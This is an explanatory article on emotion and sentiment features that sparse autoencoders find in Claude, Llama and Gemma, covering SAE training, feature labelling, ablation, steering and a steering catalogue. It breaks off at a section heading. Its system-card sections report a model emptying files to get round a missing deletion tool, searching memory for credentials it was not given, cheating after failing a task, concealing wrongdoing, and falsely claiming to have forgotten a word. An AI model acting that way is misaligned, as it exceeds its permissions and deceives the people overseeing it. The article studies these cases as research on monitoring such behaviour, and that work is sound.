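# Emotion and sentiment features found by sparse autoencoders in language models

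## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features from a language model

Emotion features are components of a language model's internal activity that activate on text about a particular emotion, such as sadness, fear or calm. Sentiment features are coarser and track whether a text is positive or negative. Researchers find both with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They have reported such features in Anthropic's Claude and in two model families with publicly downloadable weights, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

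A sadness feature shows that the model's activity differs between sad text and other text. It does not show that the model is sad.

Much of the best-known evidence on emotion in language models comes from methods other than SAEs. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each vector is a direction they computed by averaging the model's activity over stories about one emotion. They found that these vectors influence the model's behavior, but they stress that this does not imply subjective experience. An emotion vector and an SAE feature can both be labeled "sadness" but measure different things, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

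### Tokens, the residual stream and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. A layer doesn't replace the vector. It takes the current one as input, computes something from it, and adds the result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the sum for layer i as

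rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here r is the running vector, called the residual stream; a is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens; and m is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next.

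An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron has one value per token, called its activation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain that many researchers gave up looking for single neurons that represent concepts such as sadness because a neuron often responds to inputs with no visible connection. In the small model they studied, one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest that this happens because of superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction spread over many neurons and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

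That diagnosis is now disputed. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition, and estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, though they grant that some neurons mix concepts. Arora and colleagues explained subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with one or two hundred neurons, a set about as small as the one they found using SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts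 at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They measured what a neuron adds to the output, whereas the older complaint was about what makes it fire, so the two observations could both be right. These results weaken the case that an SAE is necessary, but judging a given SAE feature still requires testing the feature itself.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE takes the residual-stream vector at one token, x, and approximates it by a weighted sum:

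x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each feature i has one vector dᵢ, its decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes when it is active. The number fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation on that token, and b is a constant. The dictionary width, n, is usually far larger than the number of dimensions in x. A separate set of weights eᵢ and a bias cᵢ, together the encoder, determine how active the feature is:

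fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The vectors eᵢ and dᵢ can be different.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible over a very large sample of tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet with the loss

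‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to each feature's activation, with weight λ, and so pushes most features to zero on most tokens. It includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions in proportion. The loss has no term for emotion or any other kind of meaning. If a sadness feature appears, it is because a direction for sadness helped reconstruct the model's activations on many tokens with a small sparsity penalty.

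Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active on a sample of ten million tokens. Some concepts the model knew had no feature. Sonnet could list every London borough, for example, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature. Rarer concepts needed larger SAEs. Templeton and colleagues also point out that several broad features can jointly specify something that has no feature of its own, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. The absence of a nostalgia feature in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

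The penalty above is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, explain that it shrinks all positive activations toward zero, so the SAE understates how strongly a feature is present. Their alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Even with better training, SAEs lose information. Gao and colleagues built a TopK SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million features, of which only 7% were dead. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute.

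### Sadness, funerals and two kinds of measurement

An invented example with small numbers shows what an encoder does that a simpler measurement does not. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the model uses two directions in it: (1, 0) for sadness and (0.6, 0.8) for funeral. Both have length one, and they overlap. A token with three units of sadness and two of funeral has the activation

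3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6)

One way to measure the sadness in the activation is to project the activation onto the sadness direction by taking the dot product of the two vectors. The result is 4.2, which is higher than three because each unit of funeral also extends 0.6 units along the sadness direction.

An encoder with weights (1, −0.75) gives 4.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 3, the correct amount of sadness. Its negative weight cancels the contribution from funeral, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Adding five more units of funeral without changing the sadness makes the activation (7.2, 5.6). The projection rises to 7.2, but the encoder still gives 3. Removing the sadness then lowers the projection to 4.2, the same as for the original token.

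| Ingredients | Activation | Projection onto sadness | SAE sadness feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sadness, 2 funeral | (4.2, 1.6) | 4.2 | 3 |
| 3 sadness, 7 funeral | (7.2, 5.6) | 7.2 | 3 |
| 0 sadness, 7 funeral | (4.2, 5.6) | 4.2 | 0 |

The reading of an emotion vector is a projection, so it behaves like the third column. Researchers also have to estimate the vector from text, so it can mix the emotion with other features. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write stories for 171 emotion words, twelve per topic on 100 topics for each emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the fiftieth token on, averaged again over all stories for one emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. If sad stories average three units of sadness and two of funeral, while stories in general average one unit of sadness and no funeral, the subtraction gives (4.2, 1.6) − (1, 0)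 = (3.2, 1.6), which is two units each of sadness and funeral. Scaled to length one, this vector gives readings of about 4.5 on the first token in the table and 8.9 on the second, although both tokens have the same amount of sadness.

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to limit confounds by spreading the stories over many topics and removing from each vector the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts. They still think some confounds from the stories probably remain.

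The value 3 is correct only because the example specifies which features are present and how strong they are. In a real model nobody knows this, and the division into "sadness" and "funeral" comes from the SAE's training, which might have divided them differently with a different width. A later layer might also respond to the projection, in which case 4.2 is the number that affects the output. The example is also easier for the encoder than a real model, because weights can perfectly cancel the overlap between two directions in two dimensions, but not the overlaps among millions of directions in a few thousand dimensions. In a real model, the SAE therefore depends on few features being active at once and on biases that keep small leftovers below zero.

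Passing an emotion vector through an SAE gives a misleading picture of which features the vector contains. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tested a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. They made it by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts. The vector was much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the encoder's biases largely determined the result. Four of its five most active features were also among the top five for a vector of zeros, and the strongest feature scored 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zero vector. Lengthening the vector did not help, because the subtraction had removed components that every normal activation contains and that the biases are there to offset.

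The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that an SAE cannot assign negative values to features. Of the features that fired on either set of prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts that Mayne and colleagues subtracted. Their true contribution to the vector is therefore negative, but the SAE sets them to zero. Emotion vectors are also made by subtraction, so they should have the same problem, though Mayne and colleagues did not test any. They propose running the SAE on the texts themselves and then subtracting the feature activations.

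### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run the SAE over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and describe what those passages have in common. A person can write the description, but when there are millions of features, a language model usually has to. A model can also test a description by using it alone to predict where the feature will fire on new text.

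Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well a feature's description matched passages that activated it, from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the description cleanly fits the words on which the feature fired). For four features they had picked as easy cases, passages with strong activations matched the description very well, and passages with weak activations matched it less well. For instance, their Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

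This kind of check starts from passages on which the feature fired, so it cannot catch passages on which the feature should have fired but didn't. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which a feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the much broader description "stop" received a high score. An emotion label can be too broad in the same way. If the passages that activate a feature most strongly all concern bereavement, "sadness" describes them all, even though the feature may not fire on homesickness. Templeton and colleagues report that it was harder to measure how reliably a feature fires on everything its label covers, partly because it is hard to generate unbiased text about a concept.

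Features can also be labeled by their effect on the model's output. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to a direction, skipping any layers in between, and lists the tokens whose logits the direction would raise most. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied it to their emotion vectors, the "sad" vector raised the logits of "grief", "tears", "lonely" and "crying", and lowered that of "excited". The same calculation works on the decoder direction of an SAE feature. It captures only the direct effect, and the skipped layers may use the direction in other ways. Even so, Shu and colleagues cite evidence that output-based descriptions are more useful than input-based ones for controlling what a model writes.

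### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out what a feature causes, researchers have to interfere with the running model.

Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero and measuring what changes, such as the gap between the logits for "sad" and "happy". In the invented example, ablating sadness turns (4.2, 1.6) into (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly the two units of funeral. The projection of this vector onto the sadness direction is still 1.2. Removing everything along that direction would instead leave (0, 1.6), which equals two units of funeral and minus 1.2 of sadness. "We removed sadness" can therefore describe either operation, although they leave the model in different states. Some studies use mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a dataset. They do this because zero can be a value the component seldom takes, although an SAE feature's activation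 is usually zero.

Ablation is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for each feature and position. Templeton and colleagues therefore often began with attribution, which estimates the effect of ablation from the gradient of the logit gap. In their case studies, these estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured ablation effects.

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one text into a run on another. A researcher might record the sadness feature's activation while the model processes a story about a loss, then write that value into a run on a matching story without a loss. If the model's next words turn gloomy, that activation was enough to change the tone, at a strength that occurs on real text. Ablation instead tests whether the output depended on the feature where it fired.

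Steering adds a direction, multiplied by a steering coefficient, to the residual stream while the model runs. For example, if the sadness direction is (1, 0), a coefficient of 5 changes (4.2, 1.6) to (9.2, 1.6). Templeton and colleagues used a similar method called clamping, which fixes a feature at a chosen value regardless of the text. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence about what the direction can do, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths, since even the text that activates it most produces only a tenth of that activation. Strengths are also hard to compare between studies because Templeton and colleagues measure them in multiples of a feature's maximum activation, while Sofroniew and colleagues use fractions of the average length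 of the residual stream vector.

### Questions to ask of an emotion feature

Bricken and colleagues said a useful feature should both fire under conditions that make sense and have downstream effects consistent with those conditions. Analyzing emotion features requires somewhat finer distinctions.

A sadness feature might activate on the word "sad", on a description of a loss that contains no emotion word, or on a speaker who is sad at that moment. A single passage can contain all three, so finding out which one activates the feature requires texts written to separate them.

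A feature called "sadness" may cover every kind of distress or only mourning. Its breadth depends partly on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, because a larger dictionary often splits a broad feature into narrower ones, and a general feature sometimes fails to activate where a more specific one activates instead.

Ablation and steering can give different answers about what a feature does without either being wrong. If several features carry the same information about grief, removing one may barely change the output, while amplifying it fills the output with expressions of grief.

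Most published feature labels are based on the passages that activate the feature most strongly, so they describe what the feature responds to. Labels based on the logit lens instead describe the feature's direct effect on the next token. A feature labeled "sadness" is therefore usually one that activates on sad text, and whether turning it up makes the model write sadder text still has to be tested.

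## Emotion features reported in Claude models

Most of the public evidence on emotion features in Claude comes from the 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet and from system cards, the safety reports Anthropic publishes with new models. The paper describes more features and includes experiments on several of them. The system cards cover newer models and some episodes from training, but report much less testing.

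### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized production model in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their study. The share of dead features, which never activated in testing, rose from about 2% in their 1-million-feature SAE to 35% in the 4-million-feature SAE and 65% in the 34-million-feature SAE. That left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features.

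Each feature's name gives its dictionary and its number, so 1M/781220 is feature 781220 in the smallest dictionary. These are the main features in the paper that relate to emotion:

| Feature | Label | Intervention shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/781220 | Sadness, crying and grief | Ablated on one prompt |
| 1M/22623 | Need or desire to be alone | Ablated on the same prompt |
| 1M/284095 | Internal conflicts and dilemmas | Clamped to 2 times its maximum |
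| 1M/847723 | Sycophantic praise | Clamped to 5 times its maximum |
| No number given | Hatred and slurs | Clamped to 20 times its maximum |
| 34M/19922975 | Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | None |
| 34M/19415708 | Sarcastic praise | None |
| 1M/741533 | Suddenly feeling uneasy about a situation | None |
| 1M/620196 | Answering "I'm fine", or something similarly positive but insincere | None |
| 1M/194792 | Statements that machines lack emotions, consciousness or moral agency | None |

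### Sadness that the text only implies

The evidence is strongest for the sadness feature. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone right now, followed by the words "John feels". They ablated the active features one at a time and measured the effect on the logit for "sad" relative to "happy". The largest effects came from the sadness feature and a feature for wanting to be alone, which was active from the word "alone" onward. The sadness feature was active on "John feels", although the prompt contains no word for sadness.

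The passages that activate this feature most strongly are varied. One is about a woman who has just lost her husband, and another explains that a drop of water under the eye of a drawn face means the face is crying.

A feature's activation strength was a poor guide to its influence. Excluding features that fire at the very start of a text, the second and third most active features on John's prompt responded to "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone", and neither did much to explain the answer. Across this prompt and one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, the correlation between a feature's activation and the measured effect of ablating it was only 0.12. A list of the most active features on an emotional passage could therefore easily miss the ones that influence the next word.

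Still, the experiment only weakly supports the label "sadness". A feature for any kind of unpleasant state would also favor "sad" over "happy". Comparing "sad" with "angry" or "afraid" would be a harder test, but Templeton and colleagues do not report that comparison or any steering with the feature.

### Empathy, flattery and sarcasm

Templeton and colleagues found the empathy and praise features while looking for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. The empathy feature fires on lines such as "I have braces, too" and "I am also a Jew", in which the speaker claims to have something in common with the other person. None of the excerpts in the paper shows anyone responding to another person's feelings, so the alternative label, "yeah, me too", fits better. It is unknown whether the feature also fires on a letter of condolence.

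The sycophantic praise feature fires on flattery such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". To test it, Templeton and colleagues told Sonnet that they had come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replied that the saying was old and well known. With the feature clamped to five times its maximum, it called the user "an unmatched genius" and predicted that the saying would go down in history. The correction disappeared along with the neutral tone, so the feature affected what the model asserted as well as how warmly it wrote. (The steering example gives the feature's number as 1M/844723, probably a typing error.)

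The largest dictionary has a feature for sarcastic praise. One of its top examples is "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!" The wording is complimentary, so the feature seems to respond to more than positive vocabulary. But the sycophantic praise feature comes from the smallest dictionary, so the two features don't show that any single SAE separates sincere flattery from mockery. Templeton and colleagues write that the sycophancy-related features influence the model's output, but they show a result only for sycophantic praise.

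"Scaling Monosemanticity" also compared steering Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE features to a simpler method, which subtracts the model's average activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. For sycophancy, the SAE feature changed the output usefully and the subtracted vector did not. This is weak evidence about the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues, because the subtracted vectors in the Sonnet comparison came from only a handful of examples.

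### Inner conflict and hatred

The inner conflict feature is only partly emotional. Among features with decoder directions similar to its own, Templeton and colleagues found a region about balancing trade-offs near another about opposing principles and legal conflict. A region farther from these two covered emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes an inner conflict feature found in an experiment on deception. When asked to forget a word, Sonnet claimed that it had, which is impossible for a model of this kind. The feature was active at its ordinary strength just before this false answer. When the researchers clamped it to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer, so the effect is not specific to conflict, and it does not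 establish that Sonnet felt torn or that a stronger feeling made it confess.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself, at one point calling itself a "deplorable bot". They found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". A simpler explanation is that the clamp pushed the model to write hateful text while its training pushed it to condemn such text. They acknowledge that the clamp may be forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist strongly. The clamp was also well above their typical range of −10 to 10 times the maximum, and they found that values around 100 times the maximum usually reduced the output to nonsense.

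### Asking Sonnet how it feels

Templeton and colleagues also looked at which features fired when someone asked Sonnet about itself. They used four questions, including "How do you feel?" and "What is it like to be you?", and removed features that also fired on a question about the weather. The strongest remaining features included the "I'm fine" feature, the feature for statements that machines lack emotions, and features for ghosts and souls, being trapped, and AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity.

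The "I'm fine" feature may reflect ordinary politeness rather than Sonnet hiding how it felt. "How are you doing?" was one of the four questions, and people often answer it with "I'm fine" whatever their mood. The label describes how people talk to each other, because the SAE's training text contained no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring experience from any of these features, and point out that a model might use emotion features to tell someone that it has no emotions.

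### Panic and frustration in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes emotion features that fired on the model's reasoning during training. The episodes involved what Anthropic calls answer thrashing, in which the model alternates between two answers. In the printed example, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculates that the area of a triangle is 24 but keeps writing 48. It types in capitals, writes "AAGGH", suggests that a demon has possessed it, and finally answers 48.

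The cause was a mistake in the training data. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers marked as correct, and here 48 was wrongly marked as correct. This memorized answer competed with a correct calculation. Anthropic traced the model's "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem.

Anthropic reports three emotion-related features from these and similar episodes:

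- One for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing and also on many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active "in a non-spurious context" on about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes.
- One for self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping, was active on many answer-thrashing transcripts.
- One for frustration was active on some of them, and also when the model got stuck on hard problems without thrashing.

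Anthropic reports no ablation or steering of any of the three. Without such tests, it is unclear whether the panic feature contributed to the thrashing or only responded to the frantic text the model had already written. The "say 48" feature may explain the wrong answer on its own.

In some cases, the panic feature fired without any visible distress. The model may represent something like anxiety that it doesn't put into words. It is equally possible that the label is too narrow, and that the feature tracks something like a long struggle with a hard problem, of which panicky text is only the most vivid example. There is similar doubt about the frustration feature. In Anthropic's example, it fired as the model failed to solve an integral and arrived at "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" The model then wrote, "This is amazing." Ablating the features, or measuring them on calm descriptions of hard problems,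 would help distinguish these explanations.

The 0.5% estimate is the only figure in these documents for how often an emotion feature fires. It counts whole episodes, so an episode where the feature fires on one token of a very long chain of reasoning could count as much as one where it fires throughout. The estimate also depends on what Anthropic treated as "spurious", but Anthropic gives no definition of the term with the estimate. The feature fired in situations other than answer thrashing, so the estimate is not the rate of answer thrashing. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed behavior in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to occur often outside training.

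Anthropic also interviewed Opus 4.6 about the phenomenon, and the model described it as an unusually plausible source of bad experience. Some of the interviewed instances had been reading drafts of the system card, so the interviews only weakly support the feature labels.

### Guilt and hidden feelings in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) described a more systematic search. Researchers trained an SAE on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They first chose a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behavior and distress, and used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for them. They later added other features they had noticed. They then flagged any training transcript on which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers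 discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

This filter rules out some of the least interesting reasons for an emotion feature to fire. But the flags can't measure how common guilt or distress is, because a 99th-percentile threshold will flag about 1% of transcripts like those in the reference set, whatever the feature represents.

One of the flagged episodes involved a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Mythos Preview had to delete some files but, because of a bug, had no deletion tool, so it decided to empty them instead. The feature activated as the model considered this plan. Anthropic interprets the activation as a sign that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong, and worries that rewarding the workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions. This concern applies even if the feature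 represents only wrongdoing. The label also implies an emotion, but Anthropic reports no experiment that would show whether the feature responds to feeling guilty or to breaking a rule.

The card includes a steering experiment on a feature indirectly linked to emotion. In one episode, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less, often because it refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that the feature has a negative connotation that can trigger guilt or refusal at high strengths. In support, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity is slight. The feature has a cosine of 0.13 with each of those three vectors, so each accounts for less than 2% of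 the feature direction's squared length. The experiment shows that amplifying a feature can suppress the behavior it is named after, but not that an emotion is responsible.

The card also includes results for emotion vectors, which are easy to mistake for evidence about SAE features. Anthropic reports that steering toward frustration or paranoia made Mythos Preview deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. It calls these directions "emotion features" at one point, but the accompanying chart identifies them as emotion vectors.

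Anthropic applied both emotion vectors and SAE features to the model's answers to questions about its own circumstances. In answers that scored high on negative emotion vectors, researchers found active SAE features for "fake smiles", "hidden struggle" and performative behavior. In the printed example, the first two fire where the model writes about not wanting to perform emotions it doesn't feel. Anthropic concludes that these features may reflect only the literal content of the text. That seems right, since an answer that discusses faking contentment should activate a feature for faking it.

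### What outsiders cannot check

Neither the SAEs for these models nor the models' weights are public. For Sonnet, readers can browse passages from public datasets that activate each published feature and judge whether the label fits. For the system cards, they mostly have a label, a few top examples, a list of the output tokens the feature promotes and a transcript that Anthropic selected. They cannot run the panic feature on new text, ablate it during answer thrashing to see whether the thrashing stops, or search for other features that fit the same label.

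In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) points out that Anthropic reported SAE features but no emotion vectors for Mythos Preview's attempts to conceal wrongdoing, and emotion vectors but no SAE features for episodes in which the model failed at a task and then cheated. Peiris argues that the emotion vectors may be picking up the model's situation, such as having few options left, which people happen to describe in emotional language. Peiris proposes testing this by applying both methods to the same episodes, which Anthropic could do with its existing tools.

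If the concealment features activated while the emotion vectors stayed flat, monitoring based on those vectors would miss an important kind of misbehavior. If both rose together, the result would be less informative than Peiris suggests, because an emotion might be driving the behavior or both might be responding to the same situation. Peiris's objection also applies to SAE labels. An SAE learns its features without emotion labels, but people and language models choose which features to look for and what to call them, so a feature labeled "guilt" may represent rule-breaking rather than an emotion.

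Comparisons between Claude models are also unreliable, because each study used its own SAE and the Mythos Preview analyses used several early versions of the model. Anthropic's reports of frustration features in Opus 4.6 and guilt features in Mythos Preview are therefore not evidence that the models differ emotionally.

None of these documents shows how common emotion features are. The ten features in the table come from dictionaries with more than 15 million live features between them, and researchers found many of the ten while looking for something else. They found flattery and empathy in a search for sycophancy, and unease is in a list of features related to situational awareness. A search for possible dangers was more likely to find hatred than joy, so the lack of a joy or calm feature in the table is little evidence that the dictionaries don't contain one.

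Templeton and colleagues found a rough rule for when a concept gets its own feature. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, or about one mention in every 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. They did not test emotions, but if the same rule holds, nearly all common emotions should have features and rare ones may not. They also sampled features at random to compare their interpretability with that of neurons. Sorting such a sample by topic would give a first estimate of how many features concern emotion, but they report no such count.

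## A catalogue of emotion features in Llama and Gemma, tested by steering

Unlike the Claude models, Llama and Gemma have downloadable weights and public SAEs, so anyone with a good graphics card can amplify an emotion feature and read what the model then writes. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and Oliveira, 2026) reports doing this for 27 emotions in one model from each family. Its catalogue gives feature numbers, steering coefficients and success counts, and includes many features that failed.

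### Public SAEs and Neuronpedia

Training SAEs for a large model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use sets that others have released. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They cover four places in every layer, including the residual stream, and each has about 32,000 or 131,000 features. In a sample of these features, He and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in about 10%.

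These SAEs were trained on the base model, which has only learned to predict text. People who chat with Llama use an instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to follow requests.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Most are for base models, but three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model have their own SAEs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2* for the newer Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their largest SAEs have about a million features, and for the instruction-tuned models they fine-tuned a second version of each on conversations. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends steering with residual-stream SAEs that have about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are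 active on a typical token.

The website Neuronpedia has a page for each feature in many public SAEs. The page for feature 37851 at layer 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B shows labels from two language models, "expressions of grief and mourning" and "grief and mourning". Its decoder direction most strongly promotes "mourning" (1.41), "mourn" (1.27), "lament" (1.25) and "grief" (1.23). The feature is active on 0.069% of tokens, or about one in 1,450.

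The page also lists the tokens whose logits the direction lowers most. They include "Favor", "Dismiss" and fragments of words in other languages, but no words for happiness, and none falls by more than 0.43. By contrast, the "sad" emotion vector of Sofroniew and colleagues lowered the logit of "excited". That vector was built by subtraction, which would explain this.

Readers can search Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* pages by label, or run a text through the model and see which features fire.

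### From 131,072 features to one for each emotion

Presa and Oliveira used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with one SAE about halfway through each model (layer 15 in Llama and layer 20 in Gemma). Each SAE has 131,072 features. The 27 emotions come from a list that the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner derived from people's reports of their own feelings.

They wrote five short scenes for each emotion in an initial set of 12 and another set of 15, and recorded which features fired on them. They wrote the scenes by hand because generated scenes would reflect how the model depicts each emotion. But features that fired on the scenes were often poor at producing the emotion, so for most emotions they relied on a three-stage search.

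The first stage uses the logit lens to score all 131,072 features, which takes seconds. For anger, they calculated how much each feature's decoder direction would raise, on average, the logits of words on a list that included "angry", "fury" and "wrath".

A language model, Qwen3-235B, then rated each of the 15 best candidates from 1 to 10 on how purely the 25 tokens the feature promotes most matched the emotion. In some searches, the model was instructed to give lower ratings to candidates that leaned toward a neighboring emotion.

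Finally, they steered the model with the two best candidates while it wrote a scene, and gave the scene to a jury of five language models. For the first 12 emotions, each juror had to choose which of the 12 best described the scene. A run counted as a hit if at least three jurors chose the target emotion.

These are eight of the first 12 emotions:

| Emotion | Llama feature (coefficient) | Hits | Tokens it promotes most | Gemma feature (coefficient) | Hits |
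|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 26040 (8) | 5/5 | wrath, glare, demanding | 2973 (800) | 2/2 |
| Embarrassment | 108100 (8) | 4/5 | embarrassment, shame, humiliation | 73267 (800) | 2/2 |
| Boredom | 39496 (8) | 3/3 | boring, boredom, bored | 81304 (800) | 2/2 |
| Confusion | 88159 (14) | 3/3 | clarify, misconception, confusion | 98404 (400) | 2/2 |
| Sadness | 86564 (8) | 5/5 | no clear pattern | 10429 (200 to 1,200) | 2/2 at each of four strengths |
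| Awe | 115327 (8) | 3/3 | atmospheric, feeling, impact | 59843 (800) | 2/2 |
| Satisfaction | 111614 (12) | 7/7 | -fully, -edly, -ful | 80649 (800) | 2/2 |
| Horror | 5109 (12) | 7/7 | -lessly, -fully, -fulness | 87450 (800) | 2/2 |

The Gemma coefficients are roughly 25 to 150 times as large as the Llama ones. Presa and Oliveira attribute this mainly to the two SAEs' decoder directions having different lengths, but that can't be the reason, because their formula scales every direction to length one before multiplying by the coefficient. The coefficient is therefore the length of the vector they add. A more likely reason is that activations are much longer in Gemma. In the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the project *LLM Emotions* found that the average activation vector at the middle layer had a length of about 6,800, so adding a vector of length 800 would be a moderate change. Presa and Oliveira don't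 report activation lengths for their two models, so their coefficients can't be used to compare how strongly they steered each one.

### Emotion words, scenes and suffixes

Seven of the first 12 Llama features promote words for the emotion itself. The clearest case is the embarrassment feature, whose top eight tokens are all forms of "embarrass", "shame" or "humiliate". The grief feature on Neuronpedia has a similar profile.

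Other features seem to set a scene. The awe feature promotes "atmospheric" and "feeling" rather than "awe" or "wonder", yet the jury read all three scenes that Llama wrote when steered with it as awe. Presa and Oliveira suggest that the feature creates an atmosphere that later layers turn into words. They also place the sadness feature in this group, but its top tokens are nearly meaningless, so they seem to have put it there mostly by elimination. The feature for aesthetic appreciation, which promotes "vase" and "beauty", falls between the two groups.

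The features for horror and satisfaction mostly promote word endings. The proposed explanation is that these endings are common in each emotion's vocabulary, as in "relentlessly" for horror and "gratefully" for satisfaction, and that later layers produce a suitable word. This explanation is incomplete, because both features promote "-fully", yet one produces horror and the other satisfaction.

Tests in other languages give the suffix explanation mixed support. The horror feature worked in both English runs but in none of the six French, Spanish and German runs, as expected if it depends on English suffixes. The satisfaction feature failed in German but worked in all four French and Spanish runs.

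The grouping depends on the logit lens, which skips the 16 layers of Llama that come after the SAE. Presa and Oliveira did not trace what those layers do with each direction, so the three groups describe what the features promote directly, but not how they work. Their term for the whole catalogue, "naming-gates", is too broad. They define a naming-gate as a feature that promotes words for the emotion, which the awe, sadness, horror and satisfaction features don't do.

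### Labels that steering contradicted

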